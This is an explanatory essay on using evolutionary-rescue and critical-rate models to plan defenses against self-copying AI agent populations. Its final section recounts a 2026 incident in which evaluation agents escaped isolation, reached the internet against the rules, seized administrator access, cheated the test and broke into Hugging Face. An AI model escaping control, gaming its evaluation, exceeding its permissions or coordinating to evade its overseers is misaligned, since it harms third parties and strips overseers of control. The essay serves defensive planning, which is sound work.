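# Critical-Rate Reasoning as a Guide to Defense Against Adaptive AI

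## What the critical rate is and why it is applied to AI

In evolutionary biology, the critical rate is the fastest rate at which a population's environment can keep worsening without the population dying out, because it can still adapt. Biologists use the idea to study which species can keep up with a warming climate. If AI agents that could copy themselves were spreading uncontrolled on the internet and changed whenever someone tried to remove them, the same idea could help defenders decide whether to act quickly and forcefully or increase the pressure slowly.

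Critical-rate reasoning implies that a strong measure deployed quickly should beat a slow redesign, and that gradual pressure should give the population time to adapt. Both claims come from models of organisms whose variants arise by chance. An AI agent might instead study a defender's measure and design a way around it, so it is far from clear that the claims hold for AI.

An adaptive AI population is a set of AI agents that copy themselves outside human control and change in response to attempts to remove them. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) lists the deliberate release of self-replicating agents among the threats to plan for, but leaves open when such populations might start to evolve on their own. A countermeasure is any action that removes copies or stops them from spreading, such as patching software, revoking credentials or shutting down servers. Pressure is abrupt when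 defenders apply countermeasures at full strength at once, and gradual when they tighten them in steps. Critical-rate reasoning starts from the population, whereas security engineers usually start from an adversary model, which is a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and can do, and design and test a defense against it.

### Evolutionary rescue

A population that can no longer replace itself will die out unless something changes. Evolutionary rescue is the recovery of such a population because better-adapted variants spread before it dies out. Bell (2017) points out in *Evolutionary Rescue* that natural selection continues in a shrinking population and better-adapted variants keep gaining share, but they save the population only if their absolute numbers can grow. A variant that declines, but more slowly than the others, will eventually make up the whole population and then disappear.

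Conservation biologists hope for evolutionary rescue, but doctors fear it because it means an infection or tumor comes back resistant to treatment. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, call it "friend or foe" and describe two research communities that developed separately around the same question. A defender facing self-copying AI agents is in the doctor's position. Bell remarks that every course of antibiotics starts an experiment in evolutionary rescue, and the same would be true of every attempt to take down an adaptive AI population.

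### A steadily moving environment

The critical rate comes from the moving-optimum model in biology. The model follows one measurable trait in a population, such as the date on which a bird lays its eggs. At any time one value of the trait is best, and birds do worse the further they are from it. The best value moves steadily, as it would if spring came earlier each year. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes how the population responds. At first the birds are close to the best date, so selection is weak and the population barely evolves, which causes it to fall behind. As the gap widens, selection strengthens and evolution speeds up. Eventually the population moves as fast as the best value does and trails it at a constant distance.

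In symbols, let the best value move by k each generation, and let selection close a fraction s of the gap each generation. Then:

next gap = (1 − s) × present gap + k

The gap stops growing when the part that selection closes, s times the gap, equals the k that the environment adds. The steady gap is therefore k/s. Now call G the largest gap at which the population can still replace its losses. The population can persist as long as k/s does not exceed G, which gives:

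critical rate = s × G

With s = 0.05 and G = 2, the critical rate is 0.1 trait units per generation. If the best value moves at half that speed, the gap settles at 1 and the population maintains its size. If it moves at 0.15, the gap grows toward 3, passing 2 in the twenty-second generation, and from then on the population shrinks. The decline then accelerates, because a smaller population loses heritable variation and so closes less of the gap each generation. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that a population that has fallen behind a steadily moving optimum gets no chance to catch up.

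The two quantities s and G have biological ingredients, which Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, set out. Write V for the heritable variance of the trait, W for the breadth of the range of trait values that the environment tolerates (also expressed as a variance), and b for the number of offspring per individual. Then s = V/(V + W), and G is roughly √(2W ln b). When V is much smaller than W, multiplying the two gives:

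critical rate ≈ V × √(2 ln b / W)

The critical rate in this formula is proportional to heritable variation, so doubling the variation doubles the rate. The number of offspring matters much less because it enters through the square root of a logarithm. A population whose members leave 1,000 offspring each instead of 2 can tolerate change only about three times as fast. Self-copying software can presumably multiply far faster than any bird, but in this model rapid copying helps a good deal less than useful differences between copies.

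The formula measures time in generations. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, restate the critical rate per unit of calendar time. On that scale, a short generation is a large advantage. If two populations have the same critical rate per generation, the one that reproduces daily can tolerate ten times as much change per month as the one that reproduces every ten days.

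In 1995 Bürger and Lynch estimated the critical rate for natural populations at about a tenth of a standard deviation of the trait per generation, a figure Bell also cites. The standard deviation measures the typical spread between individuals. The formula gives a rate of similar size. Bürger and Krall's simulations use b = 2 and W = 10, which makes G about 3.7. With a heritable variance of 0.3, s is about 0.03, so the product of G and s is about 0.11 trait units, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The 0.1 trait units in the simpler example above also match the estimate if one trait unit is one standard deviation.

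Kopp and Matuszewski treat a tenth of a standard deviation per generation as a rule of thumb, but recent work suggests a lower limit. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated about 120,000 populations with characteristics drawn from field data for up to 240,000 generations. Only about 5 percent survived to the end. The median survivor had adapted at 3 percent of a standard deviation per generation, or 1.9 percent after correcting for the survivors' unusually high mutation rates. Pagel and colleagues conclude that the maximum sustainable rate is 2 to 4 percent. Bürger and Lynch had speculated that the true value might be as low as 1 percent, so the two results conflict less than they seem to, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on its assumptions.

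The word "sustained" in the definition matters because populations can change faster for a while through heavy mortality. Kopp and Matuszewski report that during one drought, the average beak size of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations while 85 percent of the birds died. Fruit-fly breeders have sustained a change of about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations, but Pagel and colleagues note that the breeders restored the population to full size after every round of selection.

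A population may not be safe even if its environment changes more slowly than the critical rate. Bürger and Krall report that mild random fluctuations around the trend can cut the expected time to extinction by a factor of ten or more. The critical rate is an upper limit on the rate of change a population could survive, and it cannot be used to predict what the population will do below that limit.

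### A single abrupt change

When a defender shuts down a thousand servers overnight, the change is more like a single abrupt shift in the environment, after which conditions stay as they are, than like change at a steady pace. Gomulkiewicz and Holt analyzed this case in 1995 and, according to the review *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, coined the term "evolutionary rescue" for it. *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation* (Orr and Unckless, 2008) summarizes their method as comparing how long the population takes to shrink to a dangerously small size with how long selection takes to adapt it to the new conditions. If the decline takes less time, extinction is likely. If the population adapts in time, its size follows a U-shaped curve, falling at first and then recovering.

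The race has no critical rate, because the environment moves only once. The outcome depends on the size of the jump and the size of the population. This example keeps s = 0.05 and G = 2 and assumes that survival falls off along a bell curve with a variance of 10. After a jump of 3 trait units, the population shrinks for eight generations to a little under 40 percent of its original size, then recovers. After a jump of 6 units, it shrinks for 22 generations, until fewer than one individual in 100,000 is left. A population of ten thousand would almost certainly die out after the larger jump, but a population of ten million might survive.

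If the same 6 units are spread over 60 generations, at 0.1 per generation, the gap never reaches 2 and the population never shrinks. This is the theoretical basis for the advice to strike hard and for the worry that gradual pressure encourages adaptation. The example assumes that the trait can keep changing smoothly for as long as necessary. Bell doubts that it can do so indefinitely, since steady deterioration may eventually produce conditions that no possible variant can tolerate. Experiments are needed to show whether real populations behave this way.

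Sometimes rescue depends on one mutation of large effect, as when a single gene makes an insect resistant to a pesticide. Orr and Unckless derive the chance that such a mutation appears in time. Let N be the size of the population when the change strikes, u the chance per individual and generation that the saving mutation arises, r the fraction by which the population shrinks each generation, and a the advantage of the mutant over the rest. Then:

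chance of rescue ≈ 1 − exp(−2Nu(a − r)/r)

A population of 10,000 that declines by 1 percent per generation has about a 4 percent chance of being rescued by a mutation that arises once in a million and gives a 3 percent advantage. If a harsher environment doubles the rate of decline, the chance drops to 1 percent, because there are fewer individuals in which the mutation could arise and any mutants that do arise multiply more slowly.

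The formula covers only mutations that appear after the change. A population may already contain a variant that made no difference before the change but protects its carriers now. Under the milder decline, Orr and Unckless put the chance of rescue by such existing variants at about 10.5 percent, more than twice the chance from new mutations. A change that comes too fast for new variants to arise can therefore still not wipe out the population, if a suitable variant is already present.

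### From organisms to AI agents

Anyone who wants to apply these models to AI has to decide what their terms stand for. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, list such correspondences for their own model of evolving AI systems. For the models above, a reasonable set looks like this:

| Biology | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Individual | One running copy of an agent |
| Generation | One cycle of copying, from a copy's start until its own copies are running |
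| Trait | Whatever decides whether a copy stays up, such as where it runs or how its network traffic looks |
| Best trait value | The setup that current countermeasures miss |
| Movement of the best value (k) | The pace at which defenders add or tighten countermeasures |
| Mutation | A change that an agent makes to its successor's code, instructions or weights |
| Fraction of the gap closed (s) | The share of its exposure that the population removes in one copying cycle |
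| Largest tolerable gap (G) | The exposure at which new copies only just replace lost ones |
| Evolutionary rescue | Recovery after a countermeasure, through a variant that the countermeasure misses |

The quantities in the right-hand column are hard to measure. Egg-laying dates have a standard deviation, but there is no agreed scale for how exposed an AI agent is to removal, so a rate of a tenth or a fiftieth of a standard deviation per generation has no meaning yet for a population of agents. The structure of the argument might still apply if s and G are replaced with quantities that defenders can observe.

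Two of those quantities are times, because defenders respond to new variants, whereas the climate does not respond to how birds adapt. Response time is the time from the first sign of a problem until a countermeasure is in force. Redesign time is the time the AI population needs to detect a countermeasure, make a variant that survives it, test it and start spreading it. Suppose that defenders detect each new variant as soon as it starts to spread, that their response takes five days, and that a redesign takes two. Defenders then have a working countermeasure for two days in every seven. If the response took two days and the redesign five, they would have one for five days in every seven.

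Speed does not help against copies that defenders cannot reach. Coverage is the share of copies that a countermeasure can reach. At 99 percent coverage, a takedown aimed at 10,000 copies leaves 100. If those double with every copying cycle, the population returns to its old size within seven cycles without having to adapt.

The first biological assumption to fail for AI is that variants arise blindly. In biology, mutations occur regardless of whether they would help, and selection sorts them afterward. Bell writes that populations are adapted to past conditions and cannot anticipate future ones. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) starts from the failure of this assumption. He contrasts mutations to DNA, which are random, small and roughly reversible, with the directed and possibly large changes an AI system makes when it designs its successor, which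 may have little in common with its parent.

The failure affects both formulas. In the moving-optimum model, s is small because selection can only work with the variation that chance has supplied. An agent that diagnoses why its copies are disappearing and writes a fix does not have this limit. Raising s from 0.05 to 0.5 in the worked example raises the critical rate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. In the abrupt case, design raises u, the supply of variants that would save the population. If the saving variant is a hundred times more likely to arise, the chance of rescue under Orr and Unckless's formula rises from 4 percent to 98 percent. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the real values of s or u for such agents, but they show that the advice to strike hard depends on how well the agents can design fixes.

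No published work appears to calculate a critical rate for a population of AI agents. In one of the nearest models, Lo and Zhao study a single permanent change in the environment. They find that self-directed search can speed up adaptation, but they measure how long adaptation takes, not how fast a deterioration the population could survive. In another, Harris studies which traits prevail in the long run when humans decide how much computing power each lineage receives, a condition that would hardly apply to agents outside human control. Harris also notes that the AI systems in the model cannot change how they design their successors in response to what humans do, so the model omits the reaction that a defender would most need to predict.

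## The case for using it as an upper bound

However well an AI agent can design a replacement for itself, the work takes time, and at least one copy must still be running when the replacement is ready. This gives defenders an argument that does not depend on variants arising by chance:

1. A countermeasure makes the population shrink.
2. The population needs a time T to make a variant that survives the countermeasure.
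3. If the last copy disappears before T is over, no variant can save the population.
4. A countermeasure that removes every copy within T therefore succeeds, however clever the designer is.

T is the redesign time, measured from the start of the countermeasure. Cleverness matters here only insofar as it shortens T. The third premise is nearly a truism, so the argument depends on whether the measure shrinks the whole population and whether T is long enough for defenders to act. Like the critical rate, the argument gives only an upper limit and can't be used to predict what happens in slower declines.

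The argument fits designers better than it fits organisms. A lucky mutation can appear in the first generation, so rescue is possible however fast the population declines. Orr and Unckless calculate that rescuing mutations mostly arise early, while the population is still large. In a population that shrinks by 1 percent per generation, half of them arise within the first 69 generations. But deliberate design takes some minimum time, so a fast enough countermeasure can always beat it. An AI population whose copies also differ by accident could still be rescued by a lucky variation, as organisms can.

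### How fast the population has to shrink

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe the growth of an agent population as additions minus losses. Agents try to set up further agents, and some attempts succeed. Meanwhile the population loses a fixed fraction of its members because they run out of computing budget, lose access or fall to defenders. If losses exceed additions, the population declines exponentially. Call the net rate of decline r. Of N copies, N × exp(−rT) remain after time T, which is less than one copy when:

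r > ln(N)/T

For a single countermeasure, this threshold plays the same role as the critical rate when conditions worsen steadily, although it is a rate of decline rather than of environmental change. *The critical domain size of stochastic population models* has the same logarithm in its formula for the number of generations a shrinking population takes to fall to one individual.

Some copies may still survive when the expected number falls to one. In *Stochastic pharmacodynamics of a heterogeneous tumour-cell population*, Truong, Vicini and colleagues (2025) calculated how long a drug takes to kill all n tumor cells. If the drug acts at once and the cells do not divide, the average time is about (ln n + 0.577)/r, and the chance that all cells are dead by time t is about exp(−n × exp(−rt)). At the threshold, where one copy is expected to remain, that chance is only 37 percent. Raising it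 to 99 percent by the same time with 10,000 copies requires r to be 50 percent higher.

| Redesign time (T) | Halving time at the threshold | Halving time for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 day | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 4.5 minutes | 3 minutes |

These figures are for 10,000 copies. They only illustrate the formula and do not come from any study. The size of the population matters much less than the redesign time, T. A population of ten million has to shrink only 75 percent faster than one of 10,000, but if T is a tenth as long, the population has to shrink ten times faster.

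Because r is a net rate, defenders must also remove the copies that the agents add. If redesign takes ten days and the agents make no copies, defenders reach the threshold by removing 60 percent of the population each day. If the population would otherwise double daily, each copy must have an 80 percent chance of being removed each day.

*Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* (Gomulkiewicz, Krone and Remien, 2017) suggests that variants that help a little, without stopping the decline, do not delay extinction much. The paper studied populations whose members reproduce as well as die, and again found that the average time to extinction grows with the logarithm of the initial size. Evolution through new mutations did little to change it.

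The first premise can fail if agents work together. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a larger group that pools its discoveries breaks into new machines more often. In one example, a group of 16 agents shrinks but any group larger than about 463 grows, even though each agent is equally capable and the rate of loss is the same. A countermeasure that would wipe out a small population might therefore fail to shrink a large one. But once defenders push the population below the threshold and keep up the pressure, joint attempts succeed less and less often, and the decline accelerates. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and it does not establish whether real agent populations are near such a threshold.

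### How learning and search shorten the delay

Lo and Zhao offer a way to think about how much design could reduce T. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions. In every generation, one action succeeds for everyone who chose it, and the other leaves no offspring. Because the whole population faces the same luck, it does best in the long run by hedging. If the first action succeeds in 60 percent of generations, 60 percent of individuals should choose it.

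In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, the first action's chance of success jumps permanently from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions, and the rest behave in the way that suited the old ones. Lo and Zhao measure the growth the population loses by being badly adapted, which they call growth regret, and compare three ways of reducing it.

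Under Darwinian evolution, behavior is fixed and the better-adapted individuals become more common. Growth regret eventually falls at a rate of 2Δ per generation, where Δ is the growth advantage of the better-adapted individuals over the others. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, so the badly adapted majority closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap each generation. The rate becomes −2 ln(1 − λ). Under agent-directed evolution, an agent first creates n variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap up to a maximum fraction ρ. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. This adds 2G to the Lamarckian rate, where G is the average gain from the best of the n variants.

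The table uses λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and one variant per generation. Its last column applies the ln(N)/T condition to 10,000 copies, assuming that a generation takes one day and that a redesign is finished once growth regret has fallen by 99 percent. That column is an illustration, not a result from Lo and Zhao.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Generations until 1 percent of the regret remains | Halving time defenders would need |
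|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 145 | 11 days |
| Lamarckian | 0.21 | 22 | 40 hours |
| Agent-directed | 0.82 | 6.2 | 11 hours |

The Darwinian and Lamarckian rates are similar, yet the Darwinian population takes more than six times as long. The difference comes from what Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty, the long time that well-adapted individuals need to become common enough to matter when they start out rare. The delay grows as ln(1/q)/Δ, where q is their initial share. If they start as one in 10,000, it accounts for about 114 of the 145 generations. Learning removes this delay because the majority improves itself instead of waiting for a rare type to replace it. It works even if nobody is well adapted at the start. A defender facing agents that learn from one another's losses therefore cannot rely on initial rarity, as a doctor or a farmer facing resistant variants often can.

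The ranking in the table holds only if learning is fast enough. In this example, λ must exceed about 0.08. Below that, Darwinian evolution has a higher long-run rate than Lamarckian evolution.

Adding more variants helps less and less. Five per generation reduce the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and twenty reduce it only to about 3.7. On an easy problem, where one variant could close the entire gap (ρ = 1), G equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which keeps growing slowly. On harder problems, G can never exceed −ln(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, even the best possible variant leaves half the gap, and learning removes a tenth of what remains. At least 45 percent of the gap therefore survives each generation, and even an unlimited number of variants would need three generations to eliminate 99 percent of the regret. More computing power for the search will not bring T to zero unless the generations become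 shorter.

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong behavior. The agent then improves just as quickly by the evaluator's standard, and extra variants only bring it to the wrong target sooner. Suppose the evaluator favors choosing the first action 50 percent of the time when 60 percent would be best. The agent is permanently left with about a quarter of its original growth regret. Natural selection can still correct the population if some individuals have the right behavior, but in this case at only a quarter of the original Darwinian rate. Lo and Zhao cite a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. One agent earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the log markers that the test relied on. For defenders, this suggests that agents with a false picture of the defense could waste much of their search.

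The model has a single abrupt change and no extinction, so it measures how fast a population adapts, not whether it survives. The number of offspring per successful individual determines whether a population grows or shrinks, but it cancels out of growth regret. A growing population and a shrinking one that differ only in this number would therefore have the same adaptation time.

In the moving-optimum model, agents can survive change only up to a critical rate. Redesign that closes half the gap per cycle raises that rate from 0.1 to 1 trait unit per cycle. Agents that close the entire gap every cycle reach 2, the largest gap they can tolerate, and can exceed it only by anticipating the defenders' next move. Perfect redesign thus raises the critical rate per cycle by a factor of 20, whereas the gain from shorter cycles has no such ceiling. Shortening the cycle from a day to an hour raises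 the critical rate per day by another factor of 24.

### What keeps the redesign time above zero

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how an AI system that pays for its own computing might update itself. It would observe its results, propose an update, test it, deploy it, monitor the effect and roll back if necessary. For a population under attack, this means noticing the losses, working out a response, testing it and distributing it. Some of these steps can overlap, so T may be shorter than their sum, but it cannot be shorter than the slowest step the agents can't skip.

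**Noticing.** A copy that defenders have shut down cannot report what happened. The others see only that it has stopped responding, which might also mean an expired credential or an unpaid bill. A population of 10,000 that normally loses 2 percent of its copies a day expects to lose about eight an hour. A takedown that halves it every 1.8 hours removes about 3,200 in the first hour, too many to mistake for ordinary losses. A takedown fast enough to win the race is therefore also noticed quickly. Noticing the attack still doesn't reveal how it works, and little evidence may remain if every affected copy disappears at once.

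Large numbers of agents can work out a response faster, but only up to a point. Lo and Zhao mention OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 agents searched for 88 hours, then spent 17 more putting the proof into a form that a computer could check. Evading a takedown is presumably a much easier problem, but nobody was shutting down OpenAI's agents while they worked.

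Removing copies slows the redesign if the copies do the thinking. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the useful work a group can do is proportional to its size. Suppose that a redesign would take 10,000 copies a full day, and that the work divides evenly among whichever copies are still running. A population that starts with N copies and declines at a rate of r per day can do at most N/r copy-days of work before it disappears. If a population of 10,000 halves more often than about every 17 hours, that total is less than the 10,000 copy-days required, and the redesign is never finished. If the redesign took one day regardless of how many copies were running, defenders would have to halve the population every 1.8 hours to stop it.

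Orr and Unckless find the same pattern in biology, where a shrinking population produces about Nu/r potentially rescuing mutations before it dies out. The challenge that shrinks the population also reduces its supply of these mutations. The effect would be much weaker for agents that get their reasoning from a model running elsewhere, because losing copies would barely reduce their thinking power. It would also be weaker if one surviving copy could do the whole job.

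**Testing.** A proof checker gives a mathematician a definite answer within hours. Agents trying to survive a takedown have no equivalent unless they have a copy of the defense. Otherwise they must put the new variant where the countermeasure can reach it and wait. If the number of ordinary copies halves every 18 hours, one test copy lasting 18 hours is weak evidence that the variant survives better, because half of the old copies would last as long. Ten test copies all lasting 18 hours are strong evidence, since ten ordinary copies would all last that long only about one time in a thousand. A hundred test copies all lasting 1.8 hours would be equally strong evidence.

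Agents can shorten the wait for a test result by running more tests in parallel, as long as removals happen continuously. If defenders scan their systems once a night, agents can't get an answer before the next scan, however many copies they test. Defenders have more influence over testing than over any other step, because they decide when and how visibly their measures act. Each test also lets defenders see the variant before it has spread.

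Agents could deploy their best guess without testing it. Qu and colleagues consider reliable self-modification an unsolved problem, since an update can break things that worked before. A faulty update might wipe out a population with only a few copies left, though that population might have died out anyway without the update.

The **distributing** step already looks short. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an AI agent and its successors copied themselves, including the full model, across three further machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If the variant differs only in its instructions or a small piece of code, the surviving copies could presumably receive it in much less time.

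### Variants prepared in advance

This assumes that redesign begins when the countermeasure does. A population that expects an attack could start redesigning earlier. If some copies already run a variant that the countermeasure misses, the second premise is false and speed no longer helps.

In *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, Orr and Unckless (2014) compare rescue by variants that were present before the change with rescue by new mutations. Existing variants matter more than new mutations when their initial share is greater than u/r, the mutation rate divided by the rate of decline. A faster decline reduces u/r and so increases the relative importance of existing variants.

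In their 2008 calculations, doubling the rate of decline cut the chance of rescue by new mutations to about a quarter, but the chance of rescue by existing variants that had not harmed their carriers fell only from 10.5 to 9.3 percent. Alexander and colleagues report that conservation biologists and medical researchers independently reached similar conclusions: existing variants usually contribute most, especially when the original type declines rapidly. They add that this pattern rests on a limited set of scenarios and that experiments have rarely tested it.

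If the biology carries over, striking faster protects defenders mainly against variants that do not exist yet. This is a serious objection, because an AI population could prepare useful variants in advance instead of relying on luck. It could spread its copies across different cloud providers, software and credentials, and keep untried designs in reserve.

An attacker cannot prepare for a defense it knows nothing about. Criminals who write malicious software have long prepared variants in advance, but they can do this because antivirus products are on sale to everyone. In 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, announced in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* that investigators had taken over four domains and a server. The sites offered to disguise malicious software and included "counter-antivirus" services that let customers check whether antivirus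 products would detect their programs. Customers could test at leisure before an attack and start it with a variant that had already passed.

An AI population could do the same with any defense it can buy, download or probe without consequences. It would have much more trouble with a cloud provider's private detection rules, or with a measure that nobody has used before. But defenders cannot be sure that a measure works if it has never been used.

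Combining measures makes preparation harder still. Suppose defenders can choose among 20 unrelated measures and the best-prepared copies can survive ten of them. One measure picked at random fails against those copies half the time. Five picked at random and applied together fail only if all five are among the ten, which happens in about 1.6 percent of cases. This works only if the measures are unrelated, since one precaution, such as a backup that defenders do not know about, might otherwise defeat all of them.

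Preparation may also be a disadvantage until it is needed. In Orr and Unckless's 2008 calculations, existing variants that had previously put their carriers at a 1 percent disadvantage had only a 2.2 percent chance of rescuing the population under the milder decline. This was about a fifth of the chance for variants that had been neutral, because selection had kept the harmful ones rare. An agent population can choose to prepare anyway, for instance by paying for servers it does not currently need, but it will then grow more slowly than one that does not prepare.

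Preparation therefore reduces T by an amount that depends on what the agents know. If they have already tested a variant against the actual defense, the only steps left are noticing and distributing. If the variant is already in circulation, T is zero. If they have only guessed at the defense, they may still have to go through every step.

A short T causes one further difficulty, because countermeasures do not take effect everywhere at once. In the model of Truong and colleagues, most cells begin to die only after the drug has acted on them for some time, which delays the death of the last one. If the agents can see a countermeasure coming for a time d before it starts to remove copies, T − d replaces T in the condition:

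r > ln(N)/(T − d)

If a redesign takes one day and the AI has 12 hours of warning, defenders starting with 10,000 copies to remove have to halve the number remaining every 54 minutes, compared with every 108 minutes without the warning. If the redesign takes only 12 hours, no rate of removal is fast enough to guarantee success. The bound is still valid, but it no longer gives defenders a speed to aim for.

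## How fast AI agents adapt and how fast defenders respond

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a timeline of the incident, much of it accurate to the minute, which provides real figures for how fast agents adapt and how fast defenders respond. Other experiments from 2026 measured how quickly AI models can copy themselves. Copying is separate from adapting, because a countermeasure that stops an agent also stops an exact copy of it.

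### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test with some safeguards off to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal package store. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and many agents given one of those looked for a way to cheat.

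These agents changed their methods but did not modify or copy themselves. OpenAI started them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR with the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts their number in the tens of thousands. The incident therefore provides evidence about how fast agents get around obstacles and how fast a company reacts, but not about how a population of copies would grow.

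The early signs began on May 12, when an agent left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the store to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

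Heavy agent activity crashed the store late on July 4. At 19:50 UTC on July 5, responders opened a security incident. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on July 6. The rebuild removed a credential that all the agents had shared and closed the route to administrator control. That afternoon, three attempts to reach the internet through the new store failed. The leaders of the incident response still didn't know how much the agents' messages mattered.

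OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on July 8, and by 16:01 they had a new channel to communicate with one another. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset. Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on July 11 and ran their first commands there at 16:07. They went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. By July 13, they had downloaded four private code repositories.

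Activity on the message board then dropped sharply, although OpenAI had not yet realized what was happening. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19 at 12:03, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On July 20 they connected the alert to the Hugging Face intrusion, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut the research environment's network access. By July 23, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the model family most involved, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version.

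### How long the agents took

The July 6 rebuild closed two routes, and the agents took much longer to replace one than the other. They regained internet access within about 24 hours of the evaluations resuming, but needed about six days to regain administrator control. Attempts on July 9 failed, and an attack through another flaw succeeded on July 13. Redesign time therefore depends on how many other routes a countermeasure leaves open as well as on the agents, so defenders cannot calculate T from an agent's capability alone.

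Neither figure cleanly measures redesign time. The agents that started on July 7 were new runs looking for a way through, and they had not watched an old method fail. But OpenAI's own training had in effect prepared the main model for the countermeasure. The company had trained it during the weeks when the first message board was open, and concluded that training had reinforced the habit of using improvised channels.

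Preparation mattered again on July 19, when agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to create new administrator credentials. They had to redesign almost nothing, because the means of getting back in remained after the agents that made it were gone. Removing agents is therefore not enough if others can still find their tools and stolen keys.

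Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, says that agents developed a general cheat for the ExploitGym test within four hours. The cheat gave them the correct answer to any task, even an unsolvable one. One agent suggested the idea within an hour of the new message board's creation, and another later confirmed that it worked. The four hours cover only developing and checking a new method, because the cheat did not have to survive a countermeasure.

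Some later steps were even faster. According to the timeline, one attack on Hugging Face first succeeded 86 minutes after it was built, and another after 36 minutes. After the first of these attacks, stolen credentials took 26 minutes to appear on the message board. Hundreds of agents were using the same method within hours, because they only had to share instructions to spread it.

Communication also let some agents take risks for others, such as deliberately ending their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone.

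The agents assumed that the scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had not reached by the intended route. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the four-hour cheat would have worked. From the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began, most activity on the board went into getting around this nonexistent check. Hundreds of agents thus spent days on the kind of misdirected search that Lo and Zhao describe.

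The agents' wasted effort still did harm. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A bluff can delay agents but also lead them into the systems of an uninvolved third party.

The speed of the search depended on what OpenAI gave the agents. They were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were ones that no model had solved. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls used in its products could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The times above therefore describe persistent agents with large budgets, few safeguards and often no legitimate way to succeed. An adaptive AI population under attack might be similarly persistent, but it would have to find its own computing power.

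METR's figures are somewhat uncertain. The investigators relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyze about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they had to reconstruct many of the times. An error of minutes would not affect a comparison between hours and days, but it could matter on July 19, when the two sides were much closer. The times for that day come from OpenAI's timeline, which METR did not check.

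### How long the defenders took

OpenAI's responders worked quickly once they decided to act. In July, they replaced the package store in 5 hours and 26 minutes, and they began the first shutdowns 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert of July 19. The long delays came earlier, when people had seen something odd but did not treat it as an emergency. The first countermeasure came 40 days after the observations of late May and eight days after the alert of June 27. Faster tools would have done little to shorten either delay, because nobody had decided to use them.

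Even a response time of five and a half hours was slow compared with the agents' progress on July 19. Within three hours of the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Within four hours, they had taken control of a server outside their container. They solved one of the evaluation's intended challenges at 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

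Security teams also measure how long a flaw stays open after an attacker first uses it. On June 26, agents first used a flaw in the package store that gave them administrator control, and the rebuild closed it a little over nine days later. They used another flaw in the store on July 13, and responders closed it just under seven days later, early on July 20. The store's developer had not known about either flaw, so OpenAI had no patch to install in time. On July 19, agents also adapted a published attack on a recent, publicly known flaw. Installing patches quickly could have helped against that attack, but only a limit on what the agents could reach would have helped against the two package store attacks.

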